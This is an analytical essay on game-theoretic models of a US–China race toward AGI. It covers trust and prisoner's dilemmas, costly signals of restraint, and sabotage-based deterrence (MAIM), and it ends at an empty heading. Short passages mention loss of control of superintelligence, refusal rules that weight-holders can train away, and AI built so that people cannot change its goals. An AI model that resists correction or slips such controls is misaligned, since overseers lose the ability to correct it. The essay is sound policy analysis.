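In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Neither can therefore rely on the other's promise to pause unless something outside the game enforces it. In a trust dilemma, racing is the better choice only if the other side races. Each would pause if it were confident enough that its rival would too, so assurance alone may be enough to prevent a race.

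A simple example with invented payoffs shows how much confidence a state might need.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | −40 |
| Race | 5 | −20 |

Let *t* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 10*t* − 40(1 − *t*) on average and racing is worth 5*t* − 20(1 − *t*), so pausing is better only if *t* is above 80 per cent. Few governments would be that confident in a rival. Now suppose the state comes to believe racing could cause a catastrophe, with an expected loss of 10 if one side races and 20 if both do.

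| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | −50 |
| Race | −5 | −40 |

The state now needs only 40 per cent confidence. If racing alone had originally been worth 15 instead of 5, the first table would have been a prisoner's dilemma. The same fear would then have turned it into a trust dilemma with a threshold of 67 per cent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out in general terms when this change happens. In their model two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

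(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if *c* is the larger. For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, and a quarter of the 80-point difference between winning and losing is 20. A country will accelerate against a careful rival only if it thinks the added danger costs less than 20.

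Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI arriving in an unpredictable round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI will probably take many rounds to arrive and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating in every later round, but only if it can detect what the other has done.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued more firmly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reasoned that racing increases the danger of both great-power war and losing control of the technology, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. Under the RAND condition, this argument holds only if the people making the decisions believe that the dangers outweigh the extra chance of winning that racing would bring. If they don't, they will choose as if they were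 in a prisoner's dilemma, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the race in more detail in a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using four main variables: the capability gap between a front-runner and a laggard, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. Each state either pauses or races. They assume that pausing makes a state's system perfectly safe, while the system of a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They identify four "worlds", according to what the two states would do. The table uses their formulas to show where each world lies, assuming a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. It gives the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning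 safely. The front-runner in the last column would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice.

| World | What happens | Cost of catastrophe, equal rivals | Cost of catastrophe, clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
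| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

In this example, a clear lead removes the need for trust, but if the front-runner uses that lead to pause, the laggard sees a chance to catch up. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. When the model's uncertainty doubles, the cost at which equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The 15 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful because Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI in general, not the added risk of racing. For equal rivals, a 30 per cent risk lowers the cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause becomes stable to about 0.6, while a 5 per cent risk raises it to 2.9. But a 30 per cent risk also makes a state much less willing to pause while its rival races, because in the model the safety that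 a racer gives up turns directly into speed. The cost of catastrophe that would justify pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, even if both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence safely and takes the prize. The model therefore describes a careful race more closely than the ban on development that they want it to support. Under a real ban, neither state would win, which states might find either easier or harder to accept.

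### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow anyone down

In all these comparisons of pausing and racing, a more frightening catastrophe favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that making the catastrophe more frightening may have no effect on a race already under way. Suppose two states are both ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs 10, and AGI is worth 100 to whichever state deploys first and nothing to the other. The system has a 20 per cent chance of pursuing goals its makers did not intend and causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 500 for each side.

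- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100.

Each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000, the figures would be −130 and −200, but the advantage of going first would still be 70 because the catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling the loss from catastrophe raises the top of the range to 262.5.

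The arithmetic is right, but the cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy at the same moment with an equally safe system. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the choice would be between −30 and 0, and the catastrophe would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges this difference from the RAND model, where countries choose before the race begins. His model also assumes that systems become safer the longer their makers work on them. A state that slowed down might therefore reduce the danger by giving its rival time to be careful, but his comparison holds the deployment time fixed.

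A similar cancellation occurs in the RAND model, because once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost *c*, and the second country adds nothing to it by accelerating too. Fear of catastrophe can therefore deter a country from starting a race, but not from joining one its rival has started. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's choice affects safety, so a state that pauses while its rival races still reduces the danger somewhat, because it might win. Because of this difference, mutual pausing can become the only rational outcome in their model but never in RAND's.

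In the trust example, a second racer doubled the expected catastrophe from 10 to 20, and the state needed 40 per cent confidence that its rival would pause before it would pause too. If the catastrophe stayed at 10 however many sides raced, the state would need 57 per cent. If it were sure that its rival would race, a shared catastrophe whose size didn't depend on the number of racers could never persuade it to pause. Much of the disagreement about which game states are playing is a factual disagreement about whether one side's restraint makes the world any safer when the other side races.

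### When only one side is afraid

Suppose now that only one state in the trust example fears the catastrophe, instead of both fearing it equally. The frightened state will pause if it is more than 40 per cent sure that its rival will, but the other still needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. Both could still pause, and this is more likely if the unafraid state knows that its rival is afraid, because it then has more reason to expect a pause. A frightened government that hides its concern to look strong loses this advantage.

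But if the unafraid state would gain 15 by racing alone, it will race whatever the frightened state does. The frightened state will then race too, since it expects −40 from racing and −50 from pausing alone. It would pause alone only if it thought joining the race would add more than 20 to the expected loss from catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state chose less safety against a careless rival than against another careful state.

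Two frightened states can also race because neither knows that the other is frightened. Suppose each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival shares its fear, and expects an unafraid rival to race. Each needs that chance to be at least 40 per cent before it will pause, so both race and expect −40, when both could have had 10. If each had put the chance at 50 per cent, both could have paused. Private reassurance might not be enough, because each state, like Schelling's householder and burglar, would still have to guess what the other expected of it. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation has to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other does, and so on.

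Fear can even make a state race harder if it thinks its own work is safer than its rival's. In the example based on Tan's model, suppose a state believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Its payoff from letting the rival go first is now −150 instead of −100. The state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because its payoff from deploying would be −110. Tan calls this added motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Both sides can hold such a belief at once, though at least one of them must be wrong. Warnings about the dangers of AI could then speed up a race between developers who each think their own system is safer.

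### What changes if the assumptions do

All the detailed models above have two players, although *Racing to the Precipice* allowed for more. Roussel and colleagues justify this simplification by arguing that few states have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would make pausing harder. Suppose a state needs to be 80 per cent sure that nobody else will race, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of pausing. The state would pause if it had one rival but race if it had three, because the chance that all three pause is only 73 per cent. More players would also complicate Stafford and Trager's bargain, because a leader that reached an agreement with the nearest laggard would still have to deal with the next one.

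The results also depend on the assumed prize. In the RAND example, the danger of accelerating had to lower the payoff by at least 20 to outweigh the temptation to race, because the loser received only 20 of a possible 100. If the loser could soon copy the winner's system and receive 90, a reduction of 2.5 would be enough. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which accounts for much of the suicide region's width. He suggests that states could eliminate this region by agreeing in advance to share the prize. In the example above, though, the loser's share would have to be about 48 per cent, and the loser would have to believe that the winner would hand it over.

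The most important assumption for deterrence is that the players understand each other's motives. In the models of Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Stafford and Trager, both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other. Tan lets each side trust its own safety work more than its rival's, but does not consider what happens if a side is unsure of its rival's beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues include private information, but mainly about capability. A state may be unsure how capable its rival is, but it knows how much the rival wants to win and how decisive the race is. They point out that real states may disagree about decisiveness. A state that thought the outcome was mostly luck might then still cut corners because it believed its rival disagreed.

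## Signalling models: can a leader show that it will hold back?

Most of the race models do not specify how the winning state would treat the others. A leader with no wish to dominate its rivals can promise restraint, but so can one that plans to dominate them, and rivals who doubt the promise may attack while they still can. To convince them, the leader needs either a signal that requires a sacrifice an aggressive state would not make, or an arrangement under which even an aggressive state would keep the promise.

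### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that a government can send. It can sink costs by spending something up front that it can't recover, such as the money needed to mobilise troops. Or it can tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning. Fearon studied governments that wanted to show they would fight. In his model, they never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely, because a government that would be punished for backing down may have to fight.

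Many real signals, such as mobilising troops, cost money and also make a state readier to fight by improving its chances in a war. Slantchev modelled this combination in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that states can bluff. Fearon's reassuring result that they won't bluff may therefore not extend to military moves.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost, installment and reducible, by asking whether a state pays now or later and whether the amount depends on what it does later. Suppose the United States bases nuclear weapons in an allied country to show that it would defend that country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it afterwards is an installment cost. Quek put the running cost of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year, so the installment costs can easily come to exceed the sunk cost. A state pays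 a reducible cost now but can recover it later by doing as it said. The table applies the four kinds to a promise of restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Money already spent on making AI models obey rules |
| Installment | Later | No | Money committed to the same research in future years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Damage to its reputation if it breaks a public pledge |
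| Reducible | Now | Yes | Assets it deposits abroad and loses if it breaks its word |

### When both sides know everything and still fight

A state might convince its rival that its present intentions are good and still be attacked. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, criticised the many models in which states fight only because they are unsure of each other's strength or resolve. These models imply that if a satisfied state knew what the other side wanted, it would always rather make concessions than fight, however large the concessions. Britain in 1939 is a counterexample, because growing more certain of what Hitler wanted had made it less willing to give way.

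Powell's explanation is that power can shift between the two sides. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it for good and give the winner the rest. The rising state would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it expects 24 a year from fighting and its rival expects 56. If the rival concedes 24, it keeps 76, so both should prefer a deal.

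Now suppose both know that the rising state's chance of winning will soon jump to 80 per cent. It could then expect 64 a year from war, so its rival could keep no more than 36. The rival would do better to fight now for an expected 56 a year, provided it cares enough about later years. The rising state would rather promise its rival 56 a year for ever, keeping 44 for itself, than fight for an expected 24. But it would have every reason to break the promise once it was strong, and the rival knows this. With these numbers, war follows if the rising state's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points before the two can adjust.

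A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case, since victory would be almost certain and the winner would lose almost nothing. Powell found the same mechanism when states bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A state that agreed to give up its AI chips could face this problem too, because the concession would weaken it in every later negotiation.

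### A model of restraint

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's and Powell's models to a contest between the United States and a rival. Their game has four steps.

1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive. An aggressive one would gain *V_D* from dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival knows only how likely each type is.
2. The leader chooses how large a cost, *m*, to take on as a signal.
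3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
4. If there is no attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses *V_B*, which is more than *c*. If it doesn't, both score zero, apart from any part of the signal's cost that the leader has to bear regardless.

The game relies on the strong assumptions that an attack always works and that the leader is otherwise certain to gain the advantage. Patell and Guest solved it using symbols for the payoffs, not numbers. As an illustration, suppose an attack means a loss of 20 for each side, while domination means a loss of 100 for the rival and a gain of 60 for an aggressive leader. The rival will then attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 per cent.

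Sunk costs cannot reassure this rival. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack, since it would lose 20 if attacked. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 80, because being trusted saves it 20 and also lets it win 60 later. So any sacrifice too large for the aggressive leader is also too large for the restrained one. In most uses of costly signals, the honest party gains more from being believed, but here the dishonest party does. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whether or not it dominates anyone. In either case the rival learns only that the leader wants to avoid an attack, which it already knew.

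Tied hands can work because only a leader that breaks its promise incurs the penalty. If the penalty is 60 or more, an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating, so both types make the promise and keep it (a pooling equilibrium). The rival still cannot tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. If the penalty is only 50, the aggressive leader makes the promise, then breaks it once it has the advantage, for a net gain of 10.

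A penalty too small to deter every aggressive leader may still prevent an attack by a rival that is unsure how much such a leader would gain. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the leader is restrained, a 15 per cent chance that it would gain 40 from domination and a 15 per cent chance that it would gain 60. Without a penalty, the risk of domination is 30 per cent, and the rival attacks. A penalty of 50 would deter the leader that would gain 40, but not the one that would gain 60. This would reduce the risk to 15 per cent, which the rival would accept rather than attack.

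Reducible costs have to meet the same condition, *m* ≥ *V_D*. The leader deposits something worth at least 60 and gets it back, or keeps the use of it, as long as it holds back. But in Patell and Guest's game the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, which would bring its total loss to 80, so it would want to be very sure that the deposit would convince the rival.

### When an aggressive leader would give itself away

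None of these signals separates the two types, because an aggressive leader would always rather make the promise than be attacked. Patell and Guest found one exception. Suppose an aggressive leader also suffers a loss, *r*, if it gains a decisive advantage and does not use it, because it is afraid that the rival will catch up. It will refuse to make the promise only if being attacked is better for it than both of the alternatives:

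- making the promise and then breaking it, which is worth *V_D* − *m*;
- making the promise and keeping it, which is worth −*r*.

Separation therefore requires *m* to be at least *V_D* + *c*, which is 80 in the example, and *r* to be at least *c*, which is 20. A restrained leader then makes the promise and is safe, while an aggressive one refuses and has to fight. For this to happen, the aggressive leader must prefer a war now to holding overwhelming power and not using it. Some governments might have that preference, but it would be rash to count on it. Separation also only spares a restrained leader from being attacked by mistake, and does not prevent war with an aggressive one.

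The same fear makes medium-sized penalties less reliable. If *r* is 30 and the penalty is 75, an aggressive leader loses 15 by promising and then dominating, 20 by being attacked and 30 by keeping its promise. It therefore breaks its promise, even though the penalty is larger than the 60 it gains. Sunk costs fail to separate the types even when *r* is large, because the leader incurs them whatever it decides.

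### When the leader's power or aims change

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that a decisive advantage would make much worse. Their power-shift problem is Powell's point applied to penalties, because the penalty has to hurt a state that has become far richer and stronger than when it made the promise. A deposit worth a tenth of a country's yearly income would be worth a hundredth of it if powerful AI made the economy ten times larger. Damage to reputation may shrink as well. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it, and other states could do little to a country that no longer needed them. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, makes the same argument about treaties, which states keep partly because other states can punish cheating. Patell and Guest think a state would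 still have some reason to keep its promise, because a state that could outgrow its rivals might not want to rule over them as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone would make a pledge credible.

The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders about to gain enormous power may change their minds about using it. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival's expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V_B*. It will hold off only if this loss is no more than *c*, the cost of attacking, so *p* must be at most *c*/*V_B*. With *c* at 20 and *V_B* at 100, the limit is 20 per cent. If each change of government carries a 6 per cent chance of a turn to aggression, the cumulative chance passes that limit at the fourth change.

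Patell and Guest use this threshold to argue that drift can break the pooling equilibrium, in which both types promise and neither dominates. This follows only if the new government would gain more from dominating than it would lose from the penalty. If the penalty is 70, an aggressive leader that would gain 60 holds back, and so would a restrained leader that turned into one. The rival therefore has to judge whether the chance of drift to a government that would gain more than 70 is above 20 per cent. The simpler threshold is right when no adequate penalty exists and the rival is relying on the leader's good character.

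The leader's promise to hold back may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up within ten years, or to find some other source of strength, needs to trust the leader only until then.

### How doubt helps

So far the rival has been certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, but a real government would have doubts at every stage. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that this leader would reach it if it is, and a 40 per cent chance that the leader would then use it to dominate. The chance of being dominated is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent, and the expected loss is 10. An attack would mean a loss of 20, so the rival waits. If it were certain of the first two, the expected loss would be 40 and it would attack. To prevent that, the leader would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance that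 it would dominate from 40 per cent to 20. With the doubts in place, the rival would wait unless that estimate rose above 80 per cent.

Estimates of the first number vary widely. Delaney thinks that a country that built superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage, while a reader who had spent some time on the question put the chance below 10 per cent. If the rival agreed with the reader, its expected loss in the example would be no more than 2, and the leader would hardly need to reassure it.

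An attack can also fail. If it had a 50% chance of stopping the leader's project, it would remove half of the expected loss, so an attack costing 20 would make sense only when that loss was above 40. The risk of failure makes the rival more willing to wait, unless it thinks its chances of success are getting worse.

The leader cannot rely on such doubts lasting. If progress in AI raised each of the first two estimates to 80 per cent, the expected loss would be about 26, and the rival would attack even though it trusted the leader as much as before. A government that would lose 500 rather than 100 by being dominated would also attack, even at the original estimates. Delaney is cautious about openness for a similar reason. He expects that more shared knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but a country that learned how far ahead its adversary was might become more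 alarmed.

### Pledges, appointments and laws

Patell and Guest list many things the United States could do to make its restraint believable, starting with ordinary diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little. Regular talks are still somewhat useful because officials can learn whether the other side believes them and can repeat their assurances as governments change. A president could also appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, although no one's record shows how they would behave with a decisive advantage.

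Leaders put their reputation at stake when they make a public pledge, and laws could put more at stake by making the pledge harder to break quietly. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation. Such a law would be hard to draft. A bill introduced in 2014, which never became law, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Presidents have also found ways around existing limits. The government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and it can restrict notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress.

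The Defense Department could also give lawmakers more information about secret weapons programmes that arise from AI. Patell and Guest point out that new rules for such weapons, though meant to calm a rival, might lead it to think the weapons are coming, which could frighten it.

Patell and Guest respond to the objection that the United States would be rewarding an adversary by binding itself. They argue that it would do so for its own sake, to avoid a war that would be terrible even if it won, and that it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability during the Cold War, giving up some capacity to fight and win. A harder problem, which they leave to future research, is that a state known to be able to bind itself may face demands to do so. A rival could threaten to attack unless the leader gave up much more than the option of destroying that rival.

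### Rules built into AI systems

Reputation matters less if the leader's AI would refuse to help it dominate anyone. Developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave, and could add a rule about respecting other states' sovereignty. Such a rule would have some value as a statement of intent, even if it were easy to get around. Patell and Guest also consider a far more ambitious foreclosure guarantee, which would make domination impossible instead of merely unattractive. In the signalling model, the penalty would then no longer matter, because the leader would have no choice to make at the last step.

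They find such a guarantee very hard to achieve. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train its refusals away. The rival would have to verify that nobody had altered the models it knew about and that no others were hidden, and methods for checking AI systems cannot yet establish either. A model that refused to plan an attack could still do the general scientific research that leads to new weapons. It might also help build a successor without the rule.

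One answer to the last problem is to make each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks the rule. But that would mean building AI whose goals people cannot change, and safety researchers generally want to be able to change them so that they can correct mistakes. Another approach is to build the limits into AI chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and it would not solve the problem of general research either.

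### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

The remaining proposals are the most speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. The first is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the leader keeps its word. This is a reducible cost, and in principle it could be as large as the model requires. But if the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely for as long as it liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

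It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. They might hold their value better than money, because powerful AI needs them to run, but a leader with powerful AI might soon be able to make many more. The leader might also take back the chips it handed over by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment.

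Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that could not strike first, because they would fire only after their sensors had established that an enemy was attacking. The electronic locks that prevent anyone from launching nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individual officers and not the state. To reassure a rival, the restricted weapons would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and the rival would need to know that nobody could remove the locks. The sensors would also have to resist deception from both sides, since the leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have a motive to argue for rules that it secretly knew how to cheat.

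A simpler restriction is to make a missile disable itself when it enters the rival's airspace. This only requires tracking the missile's location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But the missile then couldn't be used to retaliate against the rival either, so a leader that relied on this method would give up some of its deterrent.

Automatic degradation works in the opposite way to the shield. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, it would damage or lock something the leader valued, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any party could report a serious breach and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty does not depend on other states daring to punish a dominant power. However,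 a rival could fake the evidence and cripple the leader without using force. A human override would guard against that, but a dominant state might use it to escape punishment. The leader could also build new systems outside the scheme.

Patell and Guest accept that no single measure is likely to be enough, but hope that several together might be. In the model, penalties add up, so two penalties of 35 would hold back a leader that stood to gain 60. In practice, some penalties could fail together, and two that do would deter little more than one. For example, a state powerful enough to ignore public opinion might also be able to seize its chips and disable the switches on its data centres.

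### Whether a rival could believe any of it

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They write that American promises to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They present no evidence about what Russian leaders would think, but the model does support their conclusion for promises with no penalty behind them, which change nothing. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately, with penalties and technical limits as well as words.

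Much of the disagreement is about how likely domination seems. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate everyone else completely. If a rival shares this belief and expects the leader to gain sole access, the first two probabilities in the earlier example are close to one, and the leader has to convince the rival that the chance of aggression is below one in five. Under those conditions, Patell and Guest also expect restraint to be very difficult. But they think real governments will be much less certain, and if so, modest measures could be enough.

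Hendrycks and Khoja would rather keep every state's AI projects visible and open to sabotage, so that nobody gains the advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and favours international cooperation to control the development of superintelligence. These approaches also need trust and verification, but if a state cheats on an agreement not to build superintelligence, others may discover it while they are still strong enough to respond. If a leader already has superintelligence and promises not to misuse it, others may learn that it lied only when it is too late to respond.

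## Strategic analysis: deterring superintelligence with threats of sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival's promise to hold back could instead threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put this threat at the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, and expected it to produce a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and may endanger everyone, including itself, if it loses control. They therefore expect a state that faces these dangers to disable the project before the rival can finish. Governments that foresee this would have little reason to try for sole possession of superintelligence.

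### How the threat would work

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. It could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the target a chance to back down before the attacker goes further. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes steps that China might take against an American project, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme step he describes is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to take the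 more extreme steps.

The main red line is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion. Researchers who only use AI as an assistant would not cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this choice because a state that automated its research while slightly ahead might soon be overwhelmingly ahead, and because people would supervise the systems very little at a time when losing control of them would be disastrous.

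Under nuclear deterrence, each side knows that if it attacks, enough of the other's weapons will survive to devastate it in return. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state would attack before its rival had attacked anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it can prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

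Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list several advantages of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and tell who is responsible, and its counterattack is very likely to get through. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these advantages matter for retaliation, which MAIM does not use. The risk of losing a data centre might deter a developer even if it would never learn who had destroyed it. This reply is fair about the damage, but it is hard to reconcile with escalating in steps, because the early steps are supposed to show the rival how determined the saboteur is. A developer that mistakes a covert attack for a software fault learns nothing about the saboteur's determination.

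David Abecassis of MIRI assessed the proposal against seven conditions, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier review of deterrence research. Deterrence works if:

- nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
- the deterrer can monitor the line;
- the deterrer can communicate it clearly;
- the challenger believes the deterrer is able to carry out its threat;
- the challenger believes the deterrer is willing to;
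- the threatened cost outweighs what the challenger would gain;
- the challenger takes costs and benefits into account.

### Where to draw the line

Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness. A line at automated research is drawn very late, because a state could go quickly from a permitted use of AI, such as writing software, to a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. If the last stage took only days or weeks, a rival might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If that proved too optimistic, they say, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line.

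MIRI would start with the earlier line. States could, for example, forbid making the most advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other states could see these activities more easily and would have more time to react. But this policy would stop much of advanced AI development, along with its benefits, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep developing AI below the line.

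The line is also hard to communicate, because AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney notes that NATO countries have no exact rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

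Both examples involve acts that everyone can recognise. A government knows when its power has failed or a foreign jet has entered its airspace, and the only doubt is about how it will respond. With automated research, two governments could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to narrow such disagreements, and if talks fail, an early act of sabotage would serve as a signal to the rival that it had gone too far. The rival might agree, or it might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

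### What a rival could see

A state needs evidence before it acts, and Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that evidence about AI projects will be poor. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

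Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that China was pursuing superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China gained a decisive lead.

The first mistake could be common even with good intelligence, as an invented example shows. Suppose one in 20 of the projects an agency watches is a real bid for superintelligence. The agency flags 90 per cent of real bids, but also 10 per cent of harmless projects. Out of every 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about a third of its alarms would be right. The rival in the previous section's example would attack once it put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. If every real bid would end in domination, that rival would attack after every alarm, and about two-thirds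 of its attacks would hit harmless projects. If the agency flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects, about 83 per cent of its alarms would be right.

Arnold expects the numbers to be hard to improve. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than analysts could interpret it. China's leading companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign observers, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to understate its progress. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can report on a project's progress may also be able to steal its methods, and the state being spied on cannot tell which the agent intends.

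Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the problem comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States already spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections as well. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but is supposed to use that threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as the rival's ordinary data centres, until the rival let inspectors in. MIRI knows of no precedent for that kind of coercion and thinks states would resist it as blackmail.

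American analysts have started to treat this as a practical question. Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*, for the think tank CNAS (2026), considers how AGI could change the competition between the United States and China. At an online event soon after its release, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or military strikes against Chinese data centres. If this work is only now beginning, the United States has probably not decided what evidence would show that China had crossed a red line, and China would have trouble guessing.

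### Whether sabotage would stop a project

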